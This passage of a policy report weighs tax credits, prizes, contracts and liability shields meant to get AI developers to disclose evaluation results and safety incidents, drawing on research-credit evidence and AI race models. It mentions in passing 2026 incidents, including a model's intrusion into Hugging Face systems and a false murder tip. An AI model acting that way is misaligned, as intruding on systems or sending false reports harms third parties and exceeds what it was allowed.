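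Meanwhile, the debate had turned toward taxing AI companies more. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. It could be hard to win support for a new tax break for the same industry, even one intended to promote safety.

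### From research findings to incident reports

Neither plan pays a developer for reporting an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to publish the findings of subsidized research, and an evaluation result might count as one. But the developer chooses what to study, and the authorities would set the standard for publication. The required safety framework must describe procedures for responding to incidents, but it doesn't have to disclose the incidents themselves. California has since required large developers to publish a framework, so this condition would now lead them to disclose little more.

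Congress could write a credit that asks for more. The table sketches four possibilities.

| The credit pays for | Condition | What it could bring out | What an official would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | The developer files every result | Bad results as well as good ones | Whether any runs are missing |
| Monitoring and log searches | The developer reports what it finds | Incidents that nobody has noticed | Whether the search was thorough |
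| Safety research in general | The developer files a complete incident log | Known incidents and near misses | Which events belong in the log, and whether it omits any |
| Each report | An agency accepts the report | A larger number of reports | Whether the event matters, and whether the developer split one event into several |

Paying for searches addresses the delay that mattered most in 2026, the weeks or months before a developer noticed what its model had done. A duty to disclose can discourage developers from searching, and refunding part of the cost helps offset that. A fixed payment per report is the least attractive design, because it would reward incidents and invite developers to send in thousands of trivial reports.

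IRS auditors can verify a salary or an invoice, but they cannot easily tell whether an agent's odd behavior was a near miss or whether a redaction protects the public or only the developer. Congress could have another agency make these technical judgments and issue a certificate, which the IRS would then check for. The National Park Service already certifies restorations of historic buildings for a tax credit. NIST might do the same for AI disclosures, although it would need the staff and access to do it.

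Tax returns are also slow and confidential. A company that uses the calendar year as its tax year could wait until October 2027 to file the return covering an incident in January 2026. Federal law generally prevents the IRS from publishing what a return contains or sharing it with other agencies. The developer would therefore have to report the incident to a safety agency within days and later use proof of that report to claim the credit.

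A developer that hid an incident and claimed a credit for complete reporting would be making a false statement on its tax return, which company officers sign under penalty of perjury. Today, a developer that hides an incident may simply have said nothing about it.

In the previous section's hypothetical case, reporting left a developer $19.9 million worse off even after full penalty relief. A credit above that amount would persuade a developer that refuses to sign a false return, because it would have to report or give up the credit. At a 25% rate, a credit that large requires about $80 million of qualifying spending. A developer willing to lie, with a 10% chance of being caught, would expect to lose only a tenth of the credit. If it ignored the criminal penalties, the credit would have to exceed $199 million to persuade it to report.

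### Developers that owe little tax

The leading developers may owe too little tax to use a credit. Ramzanali wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable and therefore paid no federal corporate income tax. Profitable technology companies may also owe little. He gave effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against a standard rate of 21%.

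The reported losses somewhat exaggerate the problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion from Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes that loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's stock rose in value. He puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable. A growing company with positive cash flow may still owe no tax because of large deductions and past losses, but Anthropic could owe tax before a ten-year credit expires.

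If the new credit followed the rules of the existing research credit, a developer could save an unused amount for up to 20 years, but waiting would reduce its value. At a discount rate of 10%, a $10 million credit used five years from now is worth $6.2 million today.

Haykel acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote and suggested making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable. If the credit is refundable, the government pays the developer the unused part in cash. If it is transferable, the developer can sell it to a company that owes tax. If the buyer paid 90 cents on the dollar for a $10 million credit, the developer would receive $9 million, the buyer would keep $1 million, and the Treasury would lose $10 million. With a refundable credit, the full amount goes to the developer, but the credit is effectively a grant and would lose some of the political appeal of a tax cut.

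Arbel's buyer's credit avoids the problem because the customer claims it. Congress could also tax AI revenue or tokens, both of which Ramzanali lists as options, and reduce the tax for developers that disclose. A developer would owe either tax even in a year of heavy losses. A 1% tax on $13 billion of revenue would raise $130 million, and halving it in exchange for full evaluation results and incident reports would save the developer $65 million. Developers would be less likely to welcome this approach than a credit.

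### A small credit beside a large budget

The sums in Haykel's example are tiny by the industry's standards. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) put the research part of that spending at about $19 billion, which is more than $10 million every five hours.

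Arbel replies that the credit is meant to change how developers allocate money they already have. It would make safety work cheaper for a research director deciding where to put the next team of engineers. He compares it to the tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which redirected pharmaceutical companies that were already rich. He adds that the OpenAI safety team that was promised 20% of the company's computing power received only 1 to 2%, so even a small shift could matter.

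The reply is correct but limited. A 25% credit on each additional dollar makes a project worthwhile if the developer values it at between 75 cents and a dollar per dollar spent. It doesn't help a project the developer values at 40 cents, and shortages of researchers and computing power may limit safety work more than its price does. The reply also applies better to research than to disclosure. The main risks of publishing an embarrassing result are lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation, and a discount on salaries doesn't reduce them. For disclosure, the total size of the credit matters, because the developer weighs it against everything it would have to reveal.

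The total credit could be substantial. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range for the imbalance between capability and safety spending includes a ratio of 50 to 1. At that ratio, a developer with OpenAI's research budget would spend about $373 million a year on safety. A 25% credit on all of it would come to $93 million, more than four times the $19.9 million cost of reporting in the hypothetical case. But most of the money would pay for research the developer was already doing. If the credit covered only growth, and safety spending had risen by 10%, it would come to about $8.5 million, less than the cost of one such report. A credit that costs the Treasury little is therefore likely to be too small to buy the most costly disclosures.

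The buyer's credit would be even larger. Ten percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is $1.3 billion, although the actual credit would be smaller because not every customer would owe American tax or buy a certified system. If certification required complete evaluation results and incident reports, few developers could risk losing it. The certifying body would then face intense pressure to approve every major product.

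### When a subsidy makes a race more dangerous

Money for safety could even increase risk if it helps developers to build dangerous systems faster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, while a disaster hurts everyone. They describe performance *p* and safety *s* as

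*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power the developer devotes to performance and to safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents α and β describe how quickly performance and safety respond to more computing power, and θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. The value of *s* gives the odds that the developer avoids a disaster.

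Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a subsidy lets a developer use four times as much computing power for each purpose. Safety then changes by a factor of 2^(1−θ). If the odds of avoiding disaster began at 4 to 1, an 80% chance, the chance would rise to about 85% with θ at 0.5 and fall to about 74% with θ at 1.5. The developer would use four times as much computing power for safety in both cases. More generally, when competitors are identical, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

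Subsidizing only one developer has less predictable effects. A modest subsidy can lead its rivals to reduce their safety efforts to keep up. A very large one makes the race hopeless for them, so the favored developer can be careful and still win. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many chosen values, so the results are observed patterns, not proofs.

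The subsidy that Jensen and colleagues modelled makes all computing power cheaper, while the proposed credits would cover only safety work. That difference protects the public less if developers claim the credit for research they would have done anyway or for capability work labelled as safety. In both cases, the credit frees money for performance, as a general subsidy would. A credit that cannot be refunded or sold would also favor developers with profitable parents, such as Google, over OpenAI and Anthropic.

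Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that the number of competitors also matters. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work) split limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. With few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, but past a critical number of firms, it raises the risk of catastrophe. With that many firms, winning the race has a negative expected value, but firms continue because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

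Both models give some reason to pay for disclosure instead of research. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Emery-Xu and others in which publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. According to the university's account of the newer paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), when a firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too. Publishing evaluations and safety spending could help make such a commitment believable, though neither model includes a tax credit for doing so.

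### Contracts and prizes

Governments can reward developers without using the tax code. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with strong safety records priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. These benefits are as useful to unprofitable developers as to profitable ones. A purchasing agency can also ask for evaluation results and incident reports in the contract, and it has a direct interest in reading them. But the reward only reaches developers that want government business, and an agency that counted each reported incident against a bidder would discourage bidders from reporting incidents.

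Prizes cost less. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for about three organizations a year, with winners required to publish certain safety practices or tools. He also suggests a public leaderboard of solved safety problems. He cites a NIST-commissioned estimate that the benefits of an existing national award for quality management were about 820 times its cost. He also notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition program have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, though safer workplaces may be more likely to join. In Congress, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would create federal prizes for priority goals in AI research, according to congress.wiki's summary.

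Arbel argues that prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim, because a developer cannot keep topping a public leaderboard without real technical achievement. That may be true of solved problems, but a leaderboard gives developers no reason to publish failures. An agency could offer a prize for the year's most instructive near miss and let entrants stay anonymous until they won. Developers might well enter cases in which a safeguard worked, but they would have much less reason to enter one in which they had switched the safeguard off.

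## What do research tax credits show about paying firms through the tax code?

Congress has subsidized corporate research through the tax code since 1981, and most rich countries now do the same. Economists have measured how companies responded, and tax auditors have checked the companies' claims. Their findings are the best available guide to what a tax credit for AI safety would achieve.

### How the American subsidies work

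An American company can deduct research costs from its income and can also claim a tax credit on part of them. Through 2021, companies could deduct these costs in the year they paid them. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for research done abroad. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with that tax year, but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign research. A profitable company that spends $100 million on domestic research now saves $21 million in federal tax in the first year through the deduction. Under the 2022 rule, it would have saved $2.1 million that year and the rest later.

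The credit is in section 41 of the tax code, *Credit for increasing research activities*. The regular version pays 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount. The base depends on a company's recent sales and its past ratio of research to sales, but is at least half of the current year's qualifying spending. The law caps the ratio at 16%, so a company that spends more than 32% of its recent average sales on qualifying research always has the minimum base and earns a credit of 10% of that spending. OpenAI spent more on research in 2025 than it earned in revenue, so it would be well past that threshold if most of its research qualified.

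Companies can instead choose a simpler formula, which Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, describes as 14% of spending above half of the average for the previous three years. A company that spends $100 million every year receives 14% of $50 million, or $7 million, without increasing its research. If it spends an extra $10 million one year, it gains $1.4 million that year but loses about $700,000 over the next three years because its average has risen. The net credit is therefore about 7% of the extra spending, before a further rule that reduces the deduction by the amount of the credit.

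The original 1981 credit was worse. It offered 25% of any increase in research spending over the average of the previous three years and, like any credit that pays only for growth, gave firms a weak incentive. Rao cites an estimate that the effective rate between 1981 and 1984 averaged less than a tenth of the official rate. In her data for 1981, almost half of the companies she could match to public accounts would have lost money on the credit by doing more research.

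The research credit is not refundable. Small businesses with less than $5 million in yearly receipts can use up to $500,000 of it to offset payroll taxes, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §41*, but every frontier developer is too large to qualify.

### Do safety evaluations already qualify?

Some AI safety activities probably qualify for the research credit. To qualify, research must aim to discover technological information for a new or improved product or process, and substantially all of it must consist of experimentation. The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) puts the burden on the taxpayer to show that an activity meets every requirement. The statute excludes several activities, including routine testing for quality control, routine data collection, research after commercial production has begun, and research in the social sciences.

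Under Treasury regulations, the exclusion for quality control covers checking that a product came out as designed, but not testing whether the design is right. This exclusion applies when a car maker inspects every hundredth brake, but not when it crashes prototypes to choose between two brakes. The statute does not mention AI evaluations, so the table is only an interpretation of how the statute's general rules would apply to them.

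| Safety work | Likely to earn the credit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model during training to decide how to change it | Yes | It is part of the experiment that produces the model |
| Developing a new safeguard or test method | Usually | It is experimental, if meant for the company's own products or processes |
| Running standard tests on a finished model for its system card | Doubtful | The IRS could call it routine testing |
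| Monitoring a released model and searching old logs | Mostly no | It follows commercial release and resembles routine data collection |
| Studying how a model affects its users' opinions | No | It is social science |

Monitoring and log searches are the work most likely to uncover incidents, but they are the least likely to earn the research tax credit. A developer can still deduct their cost as an ordinary business expense. The credit may already subsidize a developer's experimental safety research without requiring it to publish anything. Congress could extend the credit to monitoring and log searches by changing the definition of qualifying work, without creating a new scheme.

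### How much more research companies do

The clearest evidence that such credits work comes from Britain. Until 2008, a company with more than €43 million in assets could claim only the less generous version of research tax relief. The government then raised the limit to €86 million. A company with €85 million in assets is much like one with €87 million, so if the two diverge after 2008, the more generous relief is the likely reason.

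Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, used confidential tax returns and patent records to compare companies on either side of the new limit. They sorted companies by their assets in 2007, before many had reason to adjust their size to the new rule. Research spending more than doubled among companies just below the limit, and their patent filings rose by about 60%. The patents are important evidence because relabeling other spending as research produces no new invention to patent.

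The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), also reports a strong response, with patent filings rising by at least 2% for each 1% fall in the cost of research. A summary from the American Economic Association, *Innovation output* (2023), gives the difference in patents as only about 5%. That is hard to reconcile with the study, since the tax relief cut the newly eligible companies' research costs by about a fifth.

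These were fairly small companies, many of them short of cash, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying the result to companies of every size. They estimate that each pound of relief produced £3.90 of research at small companies that used it to reduce their taxes, £2.90 at small companies that took it in cash, and £1.50 at large companies. They did not observe how large companies responded, so they based the £1.50 figure on the weakest response that their data from smaller companies could not rule out.

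Rao also studied large companies, using confidential American tax returns from 1981 to 1991, when Congress changed the credit several times. A company's credit rate depends partly on how much research it does, so simply comparing rates and spending would mix up cause and effect. She avoided this by calculating how each change in the law would have altered a company's rate if it had kept its earlier level of spending. She found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised the average company's ratio of research to sales by 19.8% in the short run. Small companies responded more strongly at first but later cut back, while large companies sustained their smaller increase.

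So large companies respond too, though probably by less per dollar of subsidy than small ones that need the cash. Frontier developers raise billions from investors, which makes them more like companies with easy access to finance. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that such companies do about 1.3% more research for each 1% fall in its cost. At that rate, a credit that cut the cost of safety research by 25% would increase the amount of research by about a third. For a developer that spends $373 million a year on safety, as in the previous section's example, that would be about $120 million more a year. A shortage of qualified researchers could reduce the gain, because some of the money would then go into higher salaries.

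Rao also found signs that companies changed the kind of research they did. For a few large companies, she could compare the spending that qualified for the credit with total research spending. About 37% qualified, and that share rose when the credit became more generous. She treats the finding as suggestive because she had only about 200 observations. If AI developers behave the same way, the legal definition of safety research will determine which projects they shift toward. Some of that shift could be only a relabeling of spending in their accounts.

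### How much of it is relabelling

A Chinese program made relabelling unusually easy to detect. After 2008, it cut a large company's income tax rate from 25% to 15% if the company spent more than 3% of its sales on research. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 29 million could therefore save about 10 million yuan in tax by reporting 1 million more in research.

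Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, and the companies' other administrative expenses fell sharply at that threshold. Some companies had apparently relabeled other administrative costs as research.

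The program increased reported research by 25% at large companies and 10% at small ones. Chen and colleagues modelled how companies choose between doing more research and relabelling, and fitted the model to data on the large companies. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The median participating company still did 16.4% more genuine research.

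In their simulations, a more generous tax cut increased real research but also raised the share of reported research that was relabelled spending. A tax credit for disclosure could have the same problem, because a credit large enough to outweigh a developer's fear of lawsuits would also give it a strong incentive to relabel.

Chen and colleagues also found that where relabelling is common, a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit. Fewer companies make claims, so auditors can examine each one more closely. Applicants to the Chinese program had to undergo a special audit. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the American government could audit every claim for a safety credit, whatever the credit's formula, if it had auditors who understood the work.

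British experience suggests that weaker checks can let a tax authority miss much of the error and fraud in claims. The annual cost of research relief rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23, according to HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC first estimated error and fraud in 2020–21 at £338 million. It raised the estimate to £1.13 billion after investigating a random sample of claims, as TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reported. The estimated rate of error and fraud in the small-company scheme rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

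The later figures come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and the auditor's report in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*.

| Financial year | Estimated error and fraud | Share of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13 billion | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% |
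| 2024–25 (projection) | £442 million | 5.3% |
| 2025–26 (projection) | £475 million | 5.3% |

Most of this seems to be error rather than fraud, since caseworkers in the early random checks saw signs of fraud in fewer than one claim in ten. Even after the improvement, the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) lists research relief among the reasons the auditor again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts.

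Large companies appear to do much better, with an error and fraud rate of 1.3% in 2023–24, compared with 11.1% in the small-company scheme. But HMRC checked the two groups differently. It opened enquiries into 350 claims from small and medium-sized companies, whereas its caseworkers did desk reviews of 106 claims from large ones. A desk reviewer may not notice that a project described as research was ordinary product development. For the previous year, before these reviews began, HMRC used general tax data to estimate the large-company rate at only 0.8%.

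### The orphan drug credit

Arbel's favorite precedent for an AI safety credit is the tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for these drugs. A disease now generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The act also gave each approved drug seven years of market exclusivity, during which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease.

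Companies then developed many more drugs for rare diseases. They had brought about ten to market in the decade before the act. Lewis Fermaglich and Kathleen Miller of the FDA counted 882 orphan designations that had led to an approval by the end of 2022. A designation is the FDA's decision that a drug in development qualifies for the incentives.

It is hard to say how much of this the credit achieved, because the credit and the exclusivity began together and went to the same drugs. Advances in genetics and the high prices that insurers came to accept also made rare diseases more attractive to companies. In a 2008 paper, *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Wesley Yin found a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a temporary one for the rarest. The credit lowers the cost of a trial by the same percentage for both, which suggests that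 companies also needed a market large enough to repay them.

The European Union adopted its own orphan drug law in 2000, with ten years of market exclusivity but no EU-wide tax credit, and orphan drug development grew there too. This suggests that exclusivity can account for much of the growth, although the comparison is imperfect because developers were receiving the American credit for many of the same drugs.

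Congress halved the credit to 25% starting in 2018 and left the exclusivity unchanged. It also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made the deduction for the remaining costs less valuable. For a company with enough taxable profit, the after-tax cost of a dollar of trials rose from about 33 cents to 59 cents. Approvals have not fallen steeply since then. Drugs for rare diseases made up 34 of the 59 new drugs that the FDA's drug center approved in 2018 and 28 of 55 in 2023. A steep decline should eventually have followed if the credit had been the main reason to develop these drugs, but most of the approved drugs had entered trials before the cut, and lower taxes on future profits may have offset some of the higher cost. The approvals so far rule out a sudden collapse but provide little evidence about projects that companies never began.

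The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. Rare-disease drugs became profitable products with protection from competitors, while a developer that publishes a bad test result gets no such reward. Also, drug companies reveal their results because they must submit trial data to the FDA to get approval to sell a drug, whether or not they claim the credit. American AI developers need no comparable approval.

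The orphan drug program also saw a form of relabelling. In later work, Yin found that companies sought the program's incentives for narrow subtypes of common diseases. Some subtypes are medically real, and a drug aimed at one may be a genuine advance, but the FDA has scientists who can assess such a claim.

### What companies tell the tax office

Tax authorities have obtained more information by making it a condition of relief. Since August 2023, British companies have had to submit an additional information form with each claim for research relief, describing their research projects and giving contact details and the name of any tax agent involved. According to the auditor's report, HMRC believes the form has helped reduce incorrect claims.

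The figures are consistent with that. The estimated rate of error and fraud in the small-company scheme fell from 14.7% in 2022–23 to 11.1% in 2023–24, and the later sample contained only claims filed after the form became compulsory. The number of claims then fell by 17% in 2024–25, while the relief claimed rose by 5% to £8.2 billion, as Ingham (2026) reported in *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop*. But the government had also hired more investigators and made relief for small companies less generous, so it is unclear how much the form contributed. Even with the form in place, HMRC found something wrong in 109 of the 334 sampled claims it had finished checking.

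The IRS has added a section to Form 6765, which American companies use to claim the research credit. In it, companies break down their qualifying spending by business component, meaning each product, process or piece of software that the research was meant to create or improve. They must list enough components to cover 80% of that spending, up to 50 components, and describe the information they were trying to discover. The section was optional at first, but the IRS scheduled it to become compulsory for most larger claimants in tax years beginning in 2026.

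The public learns nothing from either form. Under section 6103 of the American tax code, an official who discloses a return without authority can go to prison. Rao needed the Treasury's permission to use the returns in her study. When she repeated her analysis with credit rates estimated from companies' public accounts, she could no longer detect the credit's effect. For decades, then, outsiders could not see clearly whether a subsidy worth billions of dollars a year was working.

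Unlike companies, most tax-exempt organizations file a yearly Form 990, which the public can read. It shows their income, spending, governance and leaders' pay, although most charities can remove donors' names from the public copy. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI files one, but the company that trains the models does not.

| Filing | What it asks for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| UK additional information form | Research projects and who prepared the claim | HMRC |
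| US Form 6765 | Qualifying spending, increasingly broken down by product or process | IRS |
| US Form 990 | Finances, activities, governance and executive pay | Anyone |

Public filings can still be inaccurate. In 2004, researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University reported that 37% of charities with at least $50,000 in private donations had declared no fundraising costs on Form 990. Some may have relied on volunteers, but many had probably put the costs under another heading, since donors prefer charities with low overheads. AI developers would have a similar incentive to misreport in a public safety filing, because customers and regulators would judge them by it.

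Congress could make a safety credit more informative than the research credit. Section 6103 allows the IRS to share a return with someone the taxpayer names, so Congress could require firms claiming the credit to let the IRS share their claims with a safety agency. It could also require a separate public filing, as it does for nonprofits. Sharing with the agency would suit details that might help an attacker, and public filing would suit spending totals and lists of completed evaluations.

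### What an AI safety credit could pay for

The research credit works as well as it does because spending leaves records that an auditor can check. Several kinds of safety work also leave spending records, such as fees for outside evaluators, rental charges for computing power used in tests, and salaries for staff who search old logs for incidents. The evidence from Britain and the United States suggests that a credit would lead firms to do more of each kind of work.

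A tax credit for safety work would not ensure that the developer reported what the work uncovered. An auditor could confirm that a developer paid an evaluator $5 million and filed a report by the deadline, but not that the evaluator ran the tests most likely to embarrass its client. The auditor would also struggle to tell whether the credit had produced a new disclosure or paid for one that the developer would have made anyway, the equivalent of relabelling ordinary spending as research. HMRC underestimated error and fraud by a factor of more than three in a research tax relief scheme where companies had to account for actual spending. An incident that a developer leaves out of its report may not appear in its financial records.

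## What legal protection has been proposed for AI developers who disclose?

In the earlier hypothetical incident, lawsuits made up nearly all of what the developer stood to lose by reporting. A legislature can bar some of those lawsuits without spending public money and demand safety information in return.

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 take this approach. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, deals with mistakes by AI products used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies certify developers, and California's SB 813 would have written a similar plan into law. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, dealt with disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

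| Proposal | What the developer discloses | To whom | Protection | How the developer loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | A model card, a model specification and known limitations | The public and professional users | Immunity for errors in licensed professionals' work for clients | Recklessness or willful misconduct; a late update that leads to harm |
| Ball's plan | Whatever its certifying body requires | A private body under government oversight | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence; loss of certification |
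| SB 813 (2025 version) | Whatever its certifying body requires | A private body that the state attorney general designates | A defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage | Loss of certification |
| SB 3444 | A safety protocol and a transparency report | The public | Immunity for "critical harms" | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly; failing to publish |

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. To qualify for immunity under the bill, a developer would have to publish two documents before releasing a product and keep both up to date. The model card covers the sources of the training data, the evaluation methods, the product's performance, its intended uses and limitations, and the measures that guard against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include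 the system prompt (text the model receives but the user does not see), any "constitution" that guided the model's training, and the rules human raters follow when grading its answers. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

Some of the disclosures the RISE Act requires for immunity go beyond current practice. Anthropic publishes a constitution and OpenAI a model specification, but developers rarely publish their full instructions to raters. A developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. California also allows redactions for security reasons, but the RISE Act does not. If a system prompt explained how a model recognizes questions about biological weapons, the developer would have to either publish that explanation, which could help an attacker, or give up the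 immunity.

The standard for the model card is looser. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which keeps one developer from falling behind the others but sets no common minimum. It must describe methods and performance, but the bill does not require every result, so a developer could report only the flattering ones.

The immunity applies only if the user holds a professional license, owes the client a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. If a doctor asks an AI product for a dose, receives a figure ten times too high and prescribes it, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. If the patient had asked the same product at home, the developer would have no immunity. Most software engineers have no professional license, so the bill would rarely cover damage from faulty code. The bill leaves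 state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a "new and material failure mode". If, for example, it learns on March 1 that its product confuses two drugs with similar names, and the confusion injures a patient on March 20, the developer is still immune. If it misses the March 31 deadline and a patient is injured on April 10 because the doctor had no warning, the developer loses its immunity. The wording is unclear about whether only that patient could then sue, or anyone with a claim about the product. The broader reading would give developers a much stronger reason to publish on time.

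This deadline is the only part of the four proposals that explicitly rewards prompt disclosure of a newly discovered problem. But it runs from the date of discovery, so it is never triggered if a developer doesn't look for failures. A court might find deliberate ignorance reckless, although the plaintiff would have to show that it was deliberate.

The bill's narrow scope also limits how much disclosure it could encourage. If a quarter of the $20 million in added lawsuit costs in the hypothetical case came from professionals' work for clients, the immunity would still leave $15 million of those costs. Congress had not passed the bill by December 1, 2025, the date it was supposed to take effect.

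### Certification by private bodies

Before he worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, Dean Ball proposed a voluntary program that would protect developers from tort claims, the lawsuits in which injured people seek damages, when a customer's misuse of a model caused the harm. A private body, authorized and overseen by the government, would check that each member met a heightened standard of care. If a criminal used a member's model to write malware that shut down a factory, the factory's owner could sue the criminal but not the developer.

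Ball's plan leaves civil rights and consumer protection law untouched because it is mainly meant to prevent physical harm and property loss. He suggests that policymakers could add a risk such as algorithmic bias to the plan if they also added protection from the corresponding lawsuits. The same principle would apply to disclosure, so a certifying body's members could expect more protection as the body examined more.

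Disclosure requirements would depend on the certifying body. Ball's examples of what a governance system might encourage include publishing information about evaluations and risks, giving the government models to test before release, and sharing data on how people use them. He would have the government authorize several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. Competition might produce better inspections, but it would also give developers a reason to choose the body that inspects least closely. The plan therefore lets the government withdraw the license of a body that ignores its members' violations.

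Certification would cover the whole company. Ball argues that a model is a poor unit for regulation because developers change their models almost weekly, and a threshold that captures the most advanced models today will capture ordinary ones later. Inspecting the company would also cover models it uses only internally. This matters for incident reporting because several of the 2026 incidents happened during evaluations. A certifying body could ask for the logs of those tests, whereas the RISE Act requires documents only about products a developer releases.

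A private body could also pass safety information between rivals. Ball warns that developers who share it directly may violate antitrust law, and says they need an intermediary. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information through it, so the legal risk has not prevented all sharing.

California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a version of the idea in SB 813, with support from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. The 2025 bill would have let the state attorney general designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Developers could then have cited the certification as a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May.

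A defense protects a developer less than immunity does, because a court can often dismiss a case at the start if the defendant is immune. A developer with a defense may first have to give the plaintiff's lawyers its internal emails and test records, then prove the facts that support the defense. If the developer mainly fears what those records would reveal, the defense would help it only a little, even if it won the case.

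### Illinois and the largest disasters

SB 3444 would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The definition included disasters in which someone used a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a person did it.

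Developers in California already have to publish similar documents, so the Illinois bill would have offered a large protection in return for little new information. It also offered no protection for reporting an incident. A developer could have qualified by publishing general documents about its procedures before a disaster, without disclosing any warning signs.

The threshold also has the odd effect of granting immunity for larger harms but not smaller ones. Suppose an attacker uses a qualifying developer's model to damage a city's water system, and nobody is hurt. If the damage comes to $900 million, the city can sue the developer under ordinary law. If it comes to $1.1 billion, the developer is immune. One possible rationale is that no insurer would cover an unlimited claim and a bankrupt developer could not pay it. But a cap on damages would address that problem without eliminating the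 claim.

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the most serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses in Illinois, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, which appears to have stalled. Illinois instead adopted a framework closer to California's.

Most of the incidents that developers were slow to disclose in 2026 fall outside all four proposals. The RISE Act would not apply to the false murder tip or the visa applications, because neither involved a professional serving a client. Neither was a customer's misuse under Ball's plan, because the company itself was running the model. Neither caused the personal injury or property damage that SB 813 covered, let alone a disaster large enough to fall under SB 3444. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face is a closer case, because it might have led to a claim for damage to computer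 systems. Still, immunity under any of these plans would have given the companies little reason to report sooner.

### The case for protection

The RISE Act's findings state that unclear liability for AI errors hinders the responsible use of AI in professional services. They add that if a developer reveals little about what its product can do, professionals cannot judge when to rely on it and courts cannot fairly divide responsibility.

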